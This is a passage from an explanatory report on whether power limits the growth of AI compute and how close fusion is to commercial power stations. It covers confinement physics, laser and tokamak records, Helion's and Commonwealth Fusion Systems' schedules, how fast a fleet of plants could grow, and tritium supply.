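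Some independent researchers have also concluded that power may limit the growth of computing. An Epoch AI study from April 2025, reported in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, found that if trends continued, the leading AI system of June 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts, and that power might run short before chips or money did. By December, however, Epoch AI had published an essay on America's power problem subtitled "Why power is less of a bottleneck than you think."

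Others think the limit varies from place to place. The finance researcher Juan Arismendi-Zambrano told Live Science that the energy shortage comes less from the world's total supply than from data centres growing faster than local grids. David Mytton, who writes about data-centre energy, argued in *AI data center energy in 2026* that nobody yet knows whether chips, sites, connections or money will determine how many of the announced projects get built.

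Most of these views are compatible. Power often determines where and when a company can open a data centre. If a site has no power, its chips can go to another site after some delay, so total compute depends more on how many chips the industry can make and pay for. The argument for power as the main limit would be much stronger if large numbers of finished chips were unused because no site had power for them.

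### Growth after 2028

Nesov projected in 2025 that the computing power of the largest system a single company uses to train a model would grow much more slowly once AI companies could no longer keep raising their spending. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. Its new site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026, which would make it about 160 times as powerful as the GPT-4 system, or 3.55-fold growth per year.

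Only a 1.4-fold yearly gain came from cheaper computing, and the rest came from higher spending. The largest system cost $4 to $5 billion in 2024, and the one in Abilene was expected to cost $22 to $28 billion. At the same pace, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the 2028 system was just about affordable but the 2030 one probably was not, unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. If spending stayed flat, growth would fall to 1.4-fold a year, and it would take another 22 years to repeat the 2,000-fold increase projected for the six years to 2028.

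Some replies were more optimistic about hardware. One commenter pointed out that Nvidia makes a large profit on every chip, so competition could make computing cheaper. Nesov calculated that removing all the avoidable profit would cut the cost of a system by 60 per cent at most, which would save less than three of the 22 years. Another commenter started from the supply of chips and expected production to grow 1.3-fold a year and the chips to improve 1.2-fold, for combined growth of about 1.56-fold a year. Nesov reached almost the same figure by assuming that spending would grow by 10 per cent a year. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045.

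A more pessimistic reply was that better chips also depend on money. If spending on chips stopped growing, research budgets would too, yet each improvement tends to need more research than the last. Nesov answered that hard-to-predict changes had kept making computing cheaper for decades, but agreed that the slowdown would be worse if computing stopped getting cheaper.

Abilene had only 0.3 of its planned 1.2 gigawatts in operation by April 2026, so the largest systems may be arriving later than Nesov expected. But demand looks strong. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that customers' use of AI models appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to run them. Even strong demand can't sustain the present growth in spending for long, however. If the $670 billion of spending grew as fast as the cost of Nesov's largest systems, about 2.35-fold a year, it would reach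 11 per cent of present US output after two years and 61 per cent after four.

### How much compute would abundant energy add?

Suppose free electricity were available today wherever anyone wanted to build a data centre. The saving on electricity would buy about 7.5 per cent more compute. Companies would also get their chips running sooner. If a lack of power now delays the average new chip by six months, which is only a guess, ending the delay would bring all later growth forward by six months. This one-time shift would make compute about 1.8 times what it would otherwise have been if it kept growing 3.3-fold a year, or 1.25 times if growth had slowed to 1.55-fold a year.

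Over longer periods, the saving from free electricity depends on whether chips become more efficient as quickly as they become cheaper. If both improve by 40 per cent a year, electricity stays at 7 per cent of the cost, but if efficiency improves by only 20 per cent a year, electricity's share grows. The table compares how much compute a fixed budget would buy with free and with paid electricity.

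| Yearly improvement in computing per watt | After 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 1.07 times | 1.07 times |
| 20 per cent | 1.16 times | 2.6 times |

The lower row is an optimistic estimate of what abundant energy would add, because it assumes that buildings and cooling become cheaper as quickly as chips do. With the six-month delay also removed, abundant energy would give the world between a third more compute and about twice as much after five years. After twenty years, with compute growing 1.55-fold a year, the world would have between a third more and about three times as much. Better chips and higher spending would increase compute more than 6,000-fold over those twenty years. Fusion itself is unlikely to supply much power within the first five years.

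Ordinary power stations could probably meet the demand in the upper row. If worldwide spending grew by 10 per cent a year from $1 trillion and chips lasted five years, data centres would need about 560 gigawatts after twenty years. Growing at 3 per cent a year, world electricity supply would add about 2,700 gigawatts in that time. In the lower row, data centres would need more than nine terawatts, nearly three times the present world supply. Abundant energy would then be worth more than the table shows, because many of the chips could not run without it.

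Energy would also matter more if robots could build chip plants as quickly as anything else. In Binder's model of such an economy, energy is the slowest part to expand.

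## How close is fusion to a working power station?

No fusion machine has yet produced more electricity than it consumed. Most companies that plan fusion plants say they could sell power by 2040, and one has promised it for 2028. Senior scientists on public projects expect a pilot plant by the late 2030s at the earliest, and commercial plants around the middle of the century or long after it. Laser experiments have already drawn more energy from fusion fuel than the laser put in, and a magnetic machine due to start in 2027 will probably do the same. Turning that energy into a steady supply of electricity is much harder.

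### The reaction and its conditions

A deuterium nucleus contains one proton and one neutron, and a tritium nucleus contains one proton and two neutrons. When they fuse, they form a helium nucleus and a free neutron, and release 17.6 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. An electronvolt is a tiny unit of energy used for single particles. Burning one carbon atom releases about four electronvolts, so one fusion reaction releases roughly four million times as much.

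The neutron is much lighter than the helium nucleus, so it flies off faster and takes 14.1 MeV, or four fifths of the energy. The helium nucleus takes the other 3.5 MeV. Because it has an electric charge, a magnetic field can trap it, and its energy helps keep the fuel hot. The neutron escapes because it has no charge. A power plant would surround the fuel with a thick blanket to stop the neutrons, and the heat they produce in it would drive a turbine. The blanket would also have to make new tritium, which is very rare in nature.

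The fuel must be very hot because nuclei repel each other. Physicists give its temperature in thousands of electronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 12 million degrees. Deuterium and tritium work best at roughly 10 to 30 keV, or about 120 to 350 million degrees. At such temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei.

The fuel must also be dense enough and keep its heat long enough. The British engineer John Lawson worked out how these conditions fit together in the 1950s, and Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, reviewed how close each experiment had come to meeting them. The confinement time, τ, is the time the plasma would take to lose its heat if nothing replaced it. Ignoring the energy that the plasma radiates away, helium nuclei heat the fuel faster than it cools once

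n × τ > 12T / (⟨σv⟩ × E)

where n is the number of nuclei per cubic metre, T is the temperature, E is the 3.5 MeV from each helium nucleus, and ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily nuclei fuse at that temperature. Physicists call this ignition. At 15 keV, a plasma 250,000 times thinner than air would have to hold its heat for about two seconds. Magnets can hold a plasma that thin. A fuel capsule crushed by a laser flies apart in about a ten-billionth of a second, so its fuel has to be more than ten billion times denser.

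Researchers often score fusion experiments by the triple product, which is density multiplied by temperature and confinement time. This score can mislead because extra density can make up for a short confinement time, but nothing can make up for a low temperature. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) gives the example of MagLIF, an American experiment that crushes magnetised fuel with a huge electric current. Its triple product was high enough for a sufficiently hot plasma to release as much energy as it absorbs, but MagLIF's fuel was far too cold, reaching only 2.6 keV, or about 30 million degrees.

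### Scientific gain and engineering gain

Scientific gain, written Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put into the fuel to heat it. Engineering gain is the electricity a plant produces divided by the electricity it consumes. A machine can have a Q well above 1 and still consume much more electricity than it produces, because it loses energy when it heats the fuel and when it turns the resulting heat into electricity.

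Suppose a plant's heating systems turn half their electricity into heat in the plasma, and its turbines turn 40 per cent of all the heat into electricity. Putting one megawatt of heat into the plasma then takes two megawatts of electricity. The plasma releases that megawatt plus Q megawatts from fusion, so the turbines generate 0.4 × (Q + 1) megawatts. At a Q of 1, the plant generates 0.8 megawatts for every two it uses. It breaks even at a Q of 4 and reaches an engineering gain of 3 at a Q of 14. Magnets, refrigerators and pumps also use electricity, which raises these thresholds, while nuclear reactions in the blanket add some heat, which lowers them.

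An engineering gain of 3 is a realistic target for a power station. *Electric Power Enhancement using Spin-Polarized Fuel in Fusion Power Plants* (2025) gives figures for an early version of ARC, a plant that the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems wants to build. The plant would generate about 283 megawatts of electricity, use 93 (a third) to run itself and sell the other 190, for a gain of 3.05.

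The gap between the two kinds of gain is much wider for lasers. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, fires 192 laser beams into a small metal can, filling it with X-rays. The X-rays blast the surface off a two-millimetre fuel capsule inside the can, which makes the rest of the capsule implode. On 5 December 2022, the laser delivered about 2 megajoules (MJ) and the fuel released 3.15 MJ, a Q of 1.5. No controlled fusion experiment had exceeded a Q of 1 before.

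Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Power Conditioning* puts the electricity that drives the NIF laser's flashlamps at nearly 330 MJ per shot. The American Institute of Physics gives about 300 MJ, and the Financial Times gave 422 MJ in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). If NIF had captured all the fusion energy of its first successful shot and turned 40 per cent of it into electricity, it would have recovered about 1.3 MJ. That is 0.4 per cent of 330 MJ, and the other two estimates give similarly small fractions.

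NIF's designers built it for weapons research, so they had little reason to make the laser efficient. Less than 1 per cent of the laser's electricity reaches the target as light. With the present laser, a shot would need to release more than 800 MJ to replace the electricity it used, which means a Q of about 400. A laser with 10 per cent efficiency would lower the break-even Q to about 25, and an engineering gain of 3 would then require a Q of 75, or about 150 MJ per shot. Kim Budil, the laboratory's director, said after the 2022 result that calculations suggested shots with a large enough laser could release hundreds of megajoules.

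### The laser record

NIF has improved quickly since its first success. On 7 April 2025 it produced 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ of laser light, a Q of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). The previous record, from February 2024, was 5.2 MJ. The 8.6 MJ record still stood in November 2026, according to *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026). Even the record shot could have returned only about 3.4 MJ of electricity, or 1 per cent of what the flashlamps used.

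Much of the gain came from a small change to the capsule. Its carbon shell contains some tungsten, which shields the fuel from X-rays that would heat it too early. The tungsten used to be in a thin layer with sharp edges, and simulations suggested that those edges caused shell material to mix into the fuel and cool it. In the new capsules, the tungsten concentration rises and falls gradually. Two shots with this design produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the closest comparable shot with the old one.

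The results still vary a lot from shot to shot. The new design produced 5 MJ at its first trial in February 2025 and 8.6 MJ in April, when the team repeated it with a better-made capsule and better control of the laser. A power plant couldn't tolerate such variation. It would have to fire about 600 capsules a minute, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Inertial Fusion Energy*. By May 2025, NIF had passed a Q of 1 only eight times.

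NIF's director, Brunton (2026), reported in *National Ignition Facility Update* that debris was damaging the final optics and that his team had temporarily limited the laser to 1.9 MJ. They were refurbishing the 32 worst-affected beamlines first, and the other 160 would take a few more years. An upgrade planned for 2032 would raise the laser's energy to 2.6 MJ and the fusion yield to more than 30 MJ. At 40 per cent conversion, 30 MJ would make 12 MJ of electricity, still a small fraction of what the laser consumes.

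Inertia Enterprises, which wants to turn NIF's method into a power plant, raised $450 million in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jeff Lawson, says that no physics problem remains to be solved. That is fair about ignition, which NIF has repeated many times, but the company still needs a far more efficient laser, a much higher yield, and cheap capsules that it can fire ten times a second.

### Magnetic machines

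Most fusion companies with early target dates use magnets instead of lasers. The most common design is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold the plasma away from the walls. Part of the field comes from a strong electric current in the plasma. A stellarator creates the whole field with twisted magnets outside the plasma. It doesn't need the current, so it is easier to run continuously, but its magnets are hard to build.

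JET, a European tokamak in England that closed at the end of 2023, holds the record for fusion energy from a single magnetic experiment. It produced 59 MJ in 2021 and 69 MJ in 2023. The 69 MJ is 19 kilowatt-hours of heat, about as much energy as one H100 chip uses in a day. Q in that experiment was only 0.37, because the researchers were practising long pulses for a larger machine rather than trying for maximum gain. JET reached the highest Q of any tokamak, about two thirds, in 1997. No magnetic machine has beaten that since, partly because very few have used tritium.

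Other machines have held plasmas for much longer without producing useful fusion power. In early 2025 the Chinese tokamak EAST sustained a plasma for 1,066 seconds, and the French tokamak WEST sustained one for 1,337 seconds (just over 22 minutes). In May 2025 the German stellarator Wendelstein 7-X set a record triple product for pulses longer than 30 seconds, and held it for 43 seconds. These experiments tested how well magnets can hold a plasma and how well walls can cope with its heat, but none used tritium, so they did not test how a plasma behaves when fusion keeps it hot.

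Private machines with published measurements are much further from a Q of 1. Tokamak Energy's ST40, a small tokamak in England, reached a temperature of 9.6 keV, but the plasma lost its heat in about 12 thousandths of a second, and its triple product was less than a hundredth of what it needed to break even. General Fusion, a Canadian company, tested a method in which explosives crush the plasma. In the best experiment, according to Wurzel and Hsu's summary, the density rose almost 200-fold, but the temperature of the nuclei rose only from 0.60 to 0.63 keV. The plasma was losing heat faster than the compression could add it.

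### SPARC and ARC

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is building SPARC, the private machine most likely to beat JET. SPARC is a tokamak with unusually strong magnets, wound from a superconducting tape that carries large currents in a high magnetic field. In a tokamak, the fusion power from each cubic metre of plasma can rise with the fourth power of the field, so doubling the field allows sixteen times the power. This is why the company thinks SPARC can match much larger public machines.

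SPARC was about 80 per cent complete in July 2026, when Commonwealth Fusion Systems raised another $1 billion (Proctor, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*). The company had told investors in 2021 that SPARC would show net fusion energy by 2025. In June 2026, The Next Web's *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each* still gave late 2026 or early 2027 as the date for a plasma that mostly heats itself. Volný's *Harmonogram fúzního reaktoru*, a Czech article from October, says that SPARC should prove itself in 2027.

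*Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) gives the company's own case for success. Outside physicists used to worry most about the magnets. A prototype of the main magnet worked in 2021 and one of the pulsed magnet in 2024, and thirteen of the production magnets have since given nearly identical test results. The company designed SPARC for a Q above 10, so SPARC could fall well short of that and still pass 1. It could pass 1 with the magnets at their full 12.2 tesla and a fairly calm plasma, or with a weaker field and a plasma that holds its heat better at the edge.

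The source is a company blog, but its argument that SPARC will exceed a Q of 1 is strong, since JET came within a factor of two of that with much weaker magnets. The prospects for a power station depend more on whether SPARC gets close to a Q of 10. A Q of 2 would be historic, but it would cast doubt on the models behind ARC.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to follow SPARC with ARC, a commercial plant in Chesterfield County, Virginia. In June 2026, 58 scientists set out ARC's physics in five peer-reviewed papers. In its announcement, the company said that ARC would produce about 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power and, from the early 2030s, supply the grid with a continuous 400 megawatts of electricity (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). It also said that the papers identify areas where data from SPARC would reduce the uncertainty.

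*Steady state, core, operational optimization of an ARC-like tokamak* (2026) gives a wider range for the current design, from about 900 to 1,300 megawatts of fusion power depending on the model. The more detailed models generally predict less. If ARC produced 900 megawatts instead of 1,100 and turned 40 per cent of the heat into electricity, it would generate about 80 megawatts less electricity and sell 320 megawatts instead of 400. That would hurt its finances, but it would still be a working power station.

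A larger uncertainty is how the plasma will behave when fusion provides nearly all its heat. The helium nuclei produced by fusion supplied only about 7 per cent of the heating in JET's record pulse. In SPARC they would supply two thirds at a Q of 10. In ARC they would supply about 220 megawatts, or 91 per cent of the total, and the heating systems would supply 21.5 megawatts. Operators steer a plasma partly by adjusting its heating, and in ARC they would control less than a tenth of that heating. *Constraints on the magnetic field evolution in tokamak power plants* (2025) criticises the designs for ARC and for STEP, a planned British plant, for extrapolating from decades of experiments that never ignited. It suggests using SPARC to settle some of the open questions about control.

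ARC would also have to work in pulses. A magnet in the middle of the doughnut drives the current in the plasma, just as one coil of a transformer drives current in the other. It can do this only while its own current is changing, so the reactor must stop regularly to reset it. The turbines could keep running through these pauses only on stored heat. Such storage is fairly conventional, but the pulses would also stress the machine by repeatedly heating and cooling it.

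The schedule is tight. Volný says the company wants to start building ARC in 2027, as soon as SPARC has delivered good results. If SPARC is delayed, the company would have to delay ARC or start building it without those results. *Impact of energetic alpha particles on core turbulence* (2026) describes ARC as a design "for construction in the early 2030s". If construction starts that late, the plant cannot deliver power in the early 2030s.

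### Helion

Helion Energy, in Washington state, has promised an earlier delivery date for power than any other large fusion company. It has agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from Orion, a 50-megawatt plant it is building in the same state. Its machines fire two rings of plasma at each other, then squeeze the merged plasma with magnets. The hot plasma then expands and pushes back against the magnetic field, which drives a current in the surrounding coils. Helion wants to generate electricity this way instead of using a steam turbine.

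Direct recovery would greatly reduce the Q a plant needs. If the machine recovers a fraction r of the energy in the plasma, it breaks even when r × (1 + Q) = 1. A Q of 0.05 is enough with 95 per cent recovery, but 80 per cent recovery requires a Q of 0.25, or five times as much fusion from the same plasma. The calculation includes only energy in charged particles, because neutrons don't push on a magnetic field. Helion therefore plans to burn deuterium with helium-3, a light form of helium, although this fuel needs a higher temperature than deuterium and tritium.

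In February 2026 Helion reported that Polaris, its seventh prototype, had fused deuterium and tritium. This is useful evidence that Polaris makes a hot plasma, but many machines with no prospect of generating power have fused the same fuel. It matters more whether Polaris can recover electricity. Helion originally said that Polaris could show net electricity as soon as 2024, but has since changed the goal to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which a machine could achieve while consuming far more electricity than it produced.

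The date for Orion has slipped too. In *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, Neuhauser (2026) reported for Axios that Helion had removed from its website a prediction that Orion would produce electricity by 2028. Helion now says there that the plant will "begin initial operations" that year, but doesn't define "initial operations". Jackie Siebens, a Helion director, told a conference that Orion would certainly not reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028, and would do so in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. She said the Microsoft contract requires the plant to be connected to the grid and to begin operations by the end of 2028. It is unclear whether the plant must also supply electricity by then.

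Two physicists published criticisms of Helion's approach in 2026. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris would probably not produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses, and told Axios that some of Helion's assumptions seemed wrong "by orders of magnitude". He described himself as a pessimist about every fusion company. Karl Lackner questioned the assumption that the nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons. Hot electrons radiate energy, so the plasma loses heat much faster if they become as hot as the nuclei.

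Helion replied that its pulses are short enough to produce fusion and recover the energy before the nuclei cool, and that its recovery is much more efficient than older estimates suggest. A published measurement of the electricity going into and out of Polaris would largely settle the argument. Helion shares less of its research than its competitors, so outsiders have little reason to trust the 2028 date. Investors seem less worried. In September, a week after the Axios article, Stiffler (2026) reported in *Helion funding round grows to $500M* that the company had added $35 million to the money it raised in June.

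### ITER, China and Proxima Fusion

ITER, an international tokamak under construction in southern France, is the world's largest fusion project. It should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a Q of 10, in pulses of several minutes. It has no turbines and will never generate electricity. Under a schedule its managers announced in 2024, research starts in 2034 and experiments with deuterium and tritium start in 2039. If SPARC works, it will reach ITER's main physics goal about ten years earlier, though in much shorter pulses.

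China is building a tokamak called BEST in Hefei and plans to finish it in 2027. The country aims to have a prototype power plant by 2035, according to Proctor. China has built its recent experiments quickly, and because its laboratories are state-funded, they don't have to promise investors an early income. But the 2035 goal requires a successful burning-plasma experiment and a complete power plant within about eight years, which would be as fast as the schedule for SPARC and ARC.

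Proxima Fusion, which grew out of the German institute that runs Wendelstein 7-X, is one of the best-funded stellarator companies. It raised $518 million in the year to July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). It wants to run a demonstration stellarator in the early 2030s and a power plant later that decade. A stellarator avoids ARC's pulses and the sudden collapses of current that can damage a tokamak. But nobody has run one on deuterium and tritium, so Proxima has further to go than Commonwealth Fusion Systems to show that its plasma will produce power.

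### What no machine has shown

The most obvious gap is net electricity, but a plant that produced it for only a few minutes would still be useless to a grid. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, expects experimental machines to produce substantial fusion power within the next decade, but in bursts of perhaps 20 seconds. He told the Financial Times that nobody could sell that electricity.

Longer pulses make it harder to remove the heat. In ARC, about 240 megawatts would leave the plasma through its outer edge, which magnetic fields guide onto narrow strips of the wall. If all of it landed on a strip 10 centimetres wide running 29 metres once round the machine, the strip would receive more than 80 megawatts per square metre. ITER's tungsten tiles can take about 10 in steady operation. Designers therefore plan to add gases that make the edge of the plasma glow, which spreads the heat over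 the whole chamber. Existing tokamaks have tested this, but not at a power station's level of heat for hours or months.

Neutrons damage the wall differently, by knocking atoms out of place. ARC's wall would receive roughly 3 megawatts of neutron power per square metre. By a common rule of thumb for steel, that would displace each atom about thirty times in a year of continuous running. The metal can swell, become brittle and turn radioactive. Scientists have tested samples in fission reactors, but fission neutrons have much less energy and produce less helium inside the metal. Spain is building a facility near Granada to test materials with neutrons more like those from fusion. ARC's designers may have to choose their materials before the facility produces many results.

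A plant must also be available for most of the year. Mohamed Abdou, an emeritus professor of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, has warned that a failure inside the plasma chamber could shut down the whole plant and take months to repair. Radiation would keep people out, so robots would have to do much of the work. If a plant ran for six months between failures and each repair took three months, it would be available two thirds of the time, and a 400-megawatt plant would average about 270 megawatts. American fission reactors are available more than 90 per cent of the time. No fusion machine has run long enough for anyone to measure its failure rate, so every estimate of the price of fusion electricity includes a guess about repairs.

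Engineers can work on these problems one at a time, and none of them looks impossible. But tokamaks have produced their best results in pulses of seconds, and even with better physics, some faults will appear only after months at full power. Engineers also haven't yet bred tritium outside the laboratory.

### Promised dates and past forecasts

In a 2026 Fusion Industry Association survey, 32 of the 45 companies that answered said they could deliver commercial power by 2040. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing the Financial Times, reported this figure and Bécoulet's view that no fusion plant will join a grid in the next five to ten years. Steven Cowley, director of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is confident that a pilot plant could produce net electricity by the late 2030s, but he expects pilot plants to need about ten years of testing before commercial ones follow.

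| Who | Prediction | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Helion | Orion begins "initial operations" | 2028 |
| Helion | Orion reaches 50 megawatts | 2029 or 2030 at the earliest |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | ARC supplies the grid | Early 2030s |
| China | Prototype power plant | 2035 |
| 32 of 45 companies | Commercial power | By 2040 |
| Cowley | Pilot plant makes net electricity | By the late 2030s |
| Cowley | Commercial reactor | Around 2050 |
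| Bécoulet | Fusion joins the energy mix | 2090s |

Both groups' forecasts may be biased. Start-ups find it hard to raise money without a clear route to revenue, and one fusion executive told the Financial Times that some companies make up their promised electricity prices. Bécoulet works on a project that is decades late, which may make him too pessimistic about smaller, simpler machines. His date for fusion in the energy mix is about forty years after Cowley's date for a commercial reactor, so experts on public projects disagree with each other more than most of the companies do.

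Forecasts about fusion have been too optimistic so often that "always 20 years away" is a standing joke. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. In 1980 the US Congress set a goal of running a demonstration plant by the end of the century. NIF's managers planned to reach ignition by 2012 but needed ten more years. In 2006 ITER's members expected it to start up in 2016, and the date is now 2034.

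Supporters of fusion answer that governments never paid for the early schedules. An American plan from 1976 estimated that a demonstration plant could run by about 1990 with a very large budget but might never run with a small one, and actual spending was small. Low funding explains some of the delays, but not those of NIF and ITER, which received billions of dollars and were still at least ten years late, or Helion's missed goal for 2024.

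A lack of money may also hold back the private companies. In an earlier survey, they estimated that they would need $77 billion in total to bring their first pilot plants into operation, according to World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report*. The industry has raised about $14 billion over six years. The survey's organisers cautioned that the full $77 billion may never be needed, because many companies will merge or fail. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is better able than most to pay for a plant.

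Past delays give a rough way to correct the company's date for ARC. In 2021 the company expected SPARC to show net energy in four years, but that will now take about six, or 1.5 times as long. ITER was due to start up after ten years and will now take 28, or 2.8 times as long. If "early 2030s" means 2032, ARC is six years away on the company's schedule. Multiplying those six years by 1.5 and 2.8 gives a start between 2035 and 2043, which includes Cowley's late 2030s.

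Two projects are too few for a reliable forecast. Building ITER's parts separately in several member countries added to its delays, so the figure of 2.8 is probably too pessimistic for a single company. But both delays arose before the machines had run, and ARC will also have to solve its problems with heat, neutrons and repairs after it starts. If it then needs the ten years of testing that Cowley expects, a proven commercial design would arrive between about 2045 and 2053.

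## How fast could fusion plants multiply after the first one?

One 400-megawatt fusion plant would supply about 1/8,500 of the world's current electricity use. Fusion would speed up industry only after companies built thousands of plants, so the fleet's doubling time matters as much as the date of the first plant. If fusion grew as fast as fission and solar power did in their best decades, it would take 30 to 40 years to match today's electricity supply. Construction time and cost are likely to slow this growth more than fuel or magnets would.

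### From one plant to thousands

World electricity use averages 3.4 terawatts, which is the output of 8,500 plants of 400 megawatts running continuously. Thirteen doublings turn one plant into 8,192. The table shows how long that growth takes at three speeds. The fourth column allows for 3 per cent annual growth in world electricity use.

| Fleet doubles every | Yearly growth | Years to 8,500 plants | Years to match a growing world | Plants opened in the year the fleet reaches 8,500 |
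|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100 per cent | 13 | 14 | 4,300 |
| 2.5 years | 32 per cent | 33 | 37 | 2,100 |
| 5 years | 15 per cent | 65 | 83 | 1,100 |

Most of the energy supply would come from the last three of the thirteen doublings. The first ten would take 25 years at the middle speed, and the fleet would then supply only 12 per cent of today's electricity. If breakdowns kept each plant running only two thirds of the time, the world would need 12,750 plants, which would add only about half a doubling.

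Fission initially grew at about the pace shown in the middle row. Reactors generated about 80 TWh in 1970, 700 in 1980 and 2,000 in 1990, so output doubled about every three years in the first decade and every six or seven in the second. At the peak, builders started more than 30 reactors a year. Orders collapsed after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, and the industry now builds about five a year.

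Solar power grew from about 30 TWh in 2010 to 2,100 TWh in 2024, doubling every 2.3 years. Gas power was already mature, and its output took about 15 years to double after 2000. No large source of electricity has doubled every year for long.

### The case for factory production

Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *Scaling from research to reality* sets a goal of thousands of ARC plants on the grid by 2050. The company expects each round of manufacturing to make the next one faster and cheaper, and it is already working on its production methods. Going from one plant to 10,000 in two decades would require growth of 58 per cent a year, slightly more than the 50 per cent the company states. At 50 per cent, it would take nearly 23 years. If the first ARC opened in 2032, growth of 50 per cent a year would produce about 1,500 plants by 2050.

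The company points out that Tesla once doubled its car output in a year, and that American aircraft production grew by 120 per cent a year in the Second World War. Both cases show that factories can expand very quickly, but the manufacturers already understood their products, and each car or aircraft took weeks to build rather than years. Wartime America also had a large car industry to convert. The comparison works better for ARC's magnets and other parts than for the whole plant, which also needs foundations, a turbine hall and a grid connection at every site.

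Long construction times also tie up a lot of money. If plants take five years to build and the fleet doubles every two and a half years, three plants are under construction for every one in operation. If the fleet doubles every year, there are 31.

### Exponential growth, then linear growth

Two fusion researchers, Lopes Cardozo and Ward, have argued that a new energy industry would stop doubling long before its full fleet of plants was built. Jewell (2024), in *Commentary on ‘the interplay of the innovation cycle, build time, lifetime’*, explains their "fastest feasible growth" model. In the model, a technology grows exponentially while its makers build up their factories. Once the factories can make as many new plants a year as the finished fleet will need for replacements, the technology grows by a constant amount each year. If companies built more factories than that, some would sit idle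 once the fleet was complete.

Suppose the final fleet is 8,500 plants and each lasts 40 years. Replacing them takes about 212 plants a year, so the industry stops expanding once it can build that many. A fleet that doubles every two and a half years reaches this construction rate after 24 years, when it has about 770 plants. It needs another 40 years to reach full size, partly because the oldest plants start to retire. The total is 64 years, compared with 33 if the fleet kept doubling until it reached full size. With a doubling time of one year the total is 48 years, and with five years it is 93.

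In this model, a power station's long life slows growth, though it is normally an advantage. Nautilus' *When will fusion energy light our homes* makes the same point when it compares nuclear plants with solar panels and wind turbines. Equipment that wears out sooner gives investors more reason to pay for the factories that make it.

Jewell welcomed the model but wanted more evidence for it. She noted that it assumes a market that has stopped growing. If electricity use grew by 3 per cent a year, a fleet of 8,500 plants would need 255 additional plants a year on top of the 212 replacements, enough to keep more than twice as many factories busy. In an economy that doubled every year, factories would always have more to build, and the limit would almost disappear.

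Solar power also fits the model badly. Lopes Cardozo and Ward found that wind power had switched to linear growth in 2012 and solar, less clearly, in 2016. Linear growth means installing about the same amount each year, but the world installed about 75 gigawatts of solar panels in 2016 and about 600 in 2024. *Beyond 2050* (2025) puts the change much later, with new installations driving solar production until about 2040 and replacements gradually taking over by 2070. The model is best read as a warning that investors may not pay for factories they expect to close, and it applies mainly to an economy growing at today's pace.

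### Learning from each generation

Fast growth leaves little time to correct mistakes. Suppose a plant takes five years to build and its main faults appear after two years of operation. If the fleet, including plants under construction, doubles every two and a half years, it will contain seven plants of the original design by the time engineers can use what they learned from the first. If the fleet doubles every year, it will contain 128.

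Lopes Cardozo and Ward recommend building several different designs at once, so that engineers learn more from each generation. Today's fusion companies are already doing this collectively, though none planned it. Faster construction would also help. At the middle speed, if plants took two years to build instead of five, only three of the original design would be open or under construction.

### Breeding tritium

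The neutron from each fusion reaction can split a lithium atom in the blanket into helium and new tritium. If every neutron did so, the plant would exactly replace the tritium it burns. Some neutrons escape or are absorbed by the steel, so designers add beryllium or lead, whose nuclei can release two neutrons when a fast one hits them.

The tritium breeding ratio is the number of tritium atoms a plant makes for each one it burns. According to *Assessing the Risk of Proliferation via Fissile Material Breeding in ARC-class Fusion* (2024), the ratio must exceed 1 to make up for losses in the fuel system, tritium that soaks into materials, and radioactive decay, and to provide a reserve and a surplus for starting other plants.

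No one has shown a tritium breeding ratio above 1 in a working blanket. Britain is spending £220 million on its LIBRTI programme to demonstrate net tritium production with a powerful neutron source. According to Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *CFS named first international partner in UKAEA's LIBRTI programme* (2026), the company will build the first test pieces and use the results to check its design for ARC's blanket.

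The industry can't solve this problem by buying tritium. The world's civil stock was about 25 kilograms in 2024, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Tritium a few kilograms can make or break nuclear fusion*. Most of it belongs to Canada, whose fission reactors make it as a by-product. A plant with 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power, like ARC, would burn about 61 kilograms a year, so without breeding, the whole stock would run one such plant for about five months.

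The Logic's *Canada eyes nuclear fusion energy program laying groundwork as peers surge ahead* puts the price of tritium at $30,000 a gram, or $30 million a kilogram. ITER will also need some of the tritium stock. Coleman and Kovari's *Global supply of tritium for fusion R&D from heavy water reactors* estimated that Ontario's reactors might be able to supply only 7.4 kilograms for a demonstration plant in 2055.

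### How quickly could tritium start new plants?

With a breeding ratio of 1.05, a plant that burns 61 kilograms of tritium a year makes about 3 kilograms more than it uses. The number of new plants this surplus can start depends on the starting inventory, which is the tritium a plant needs before its own blanket can keep it supplied.

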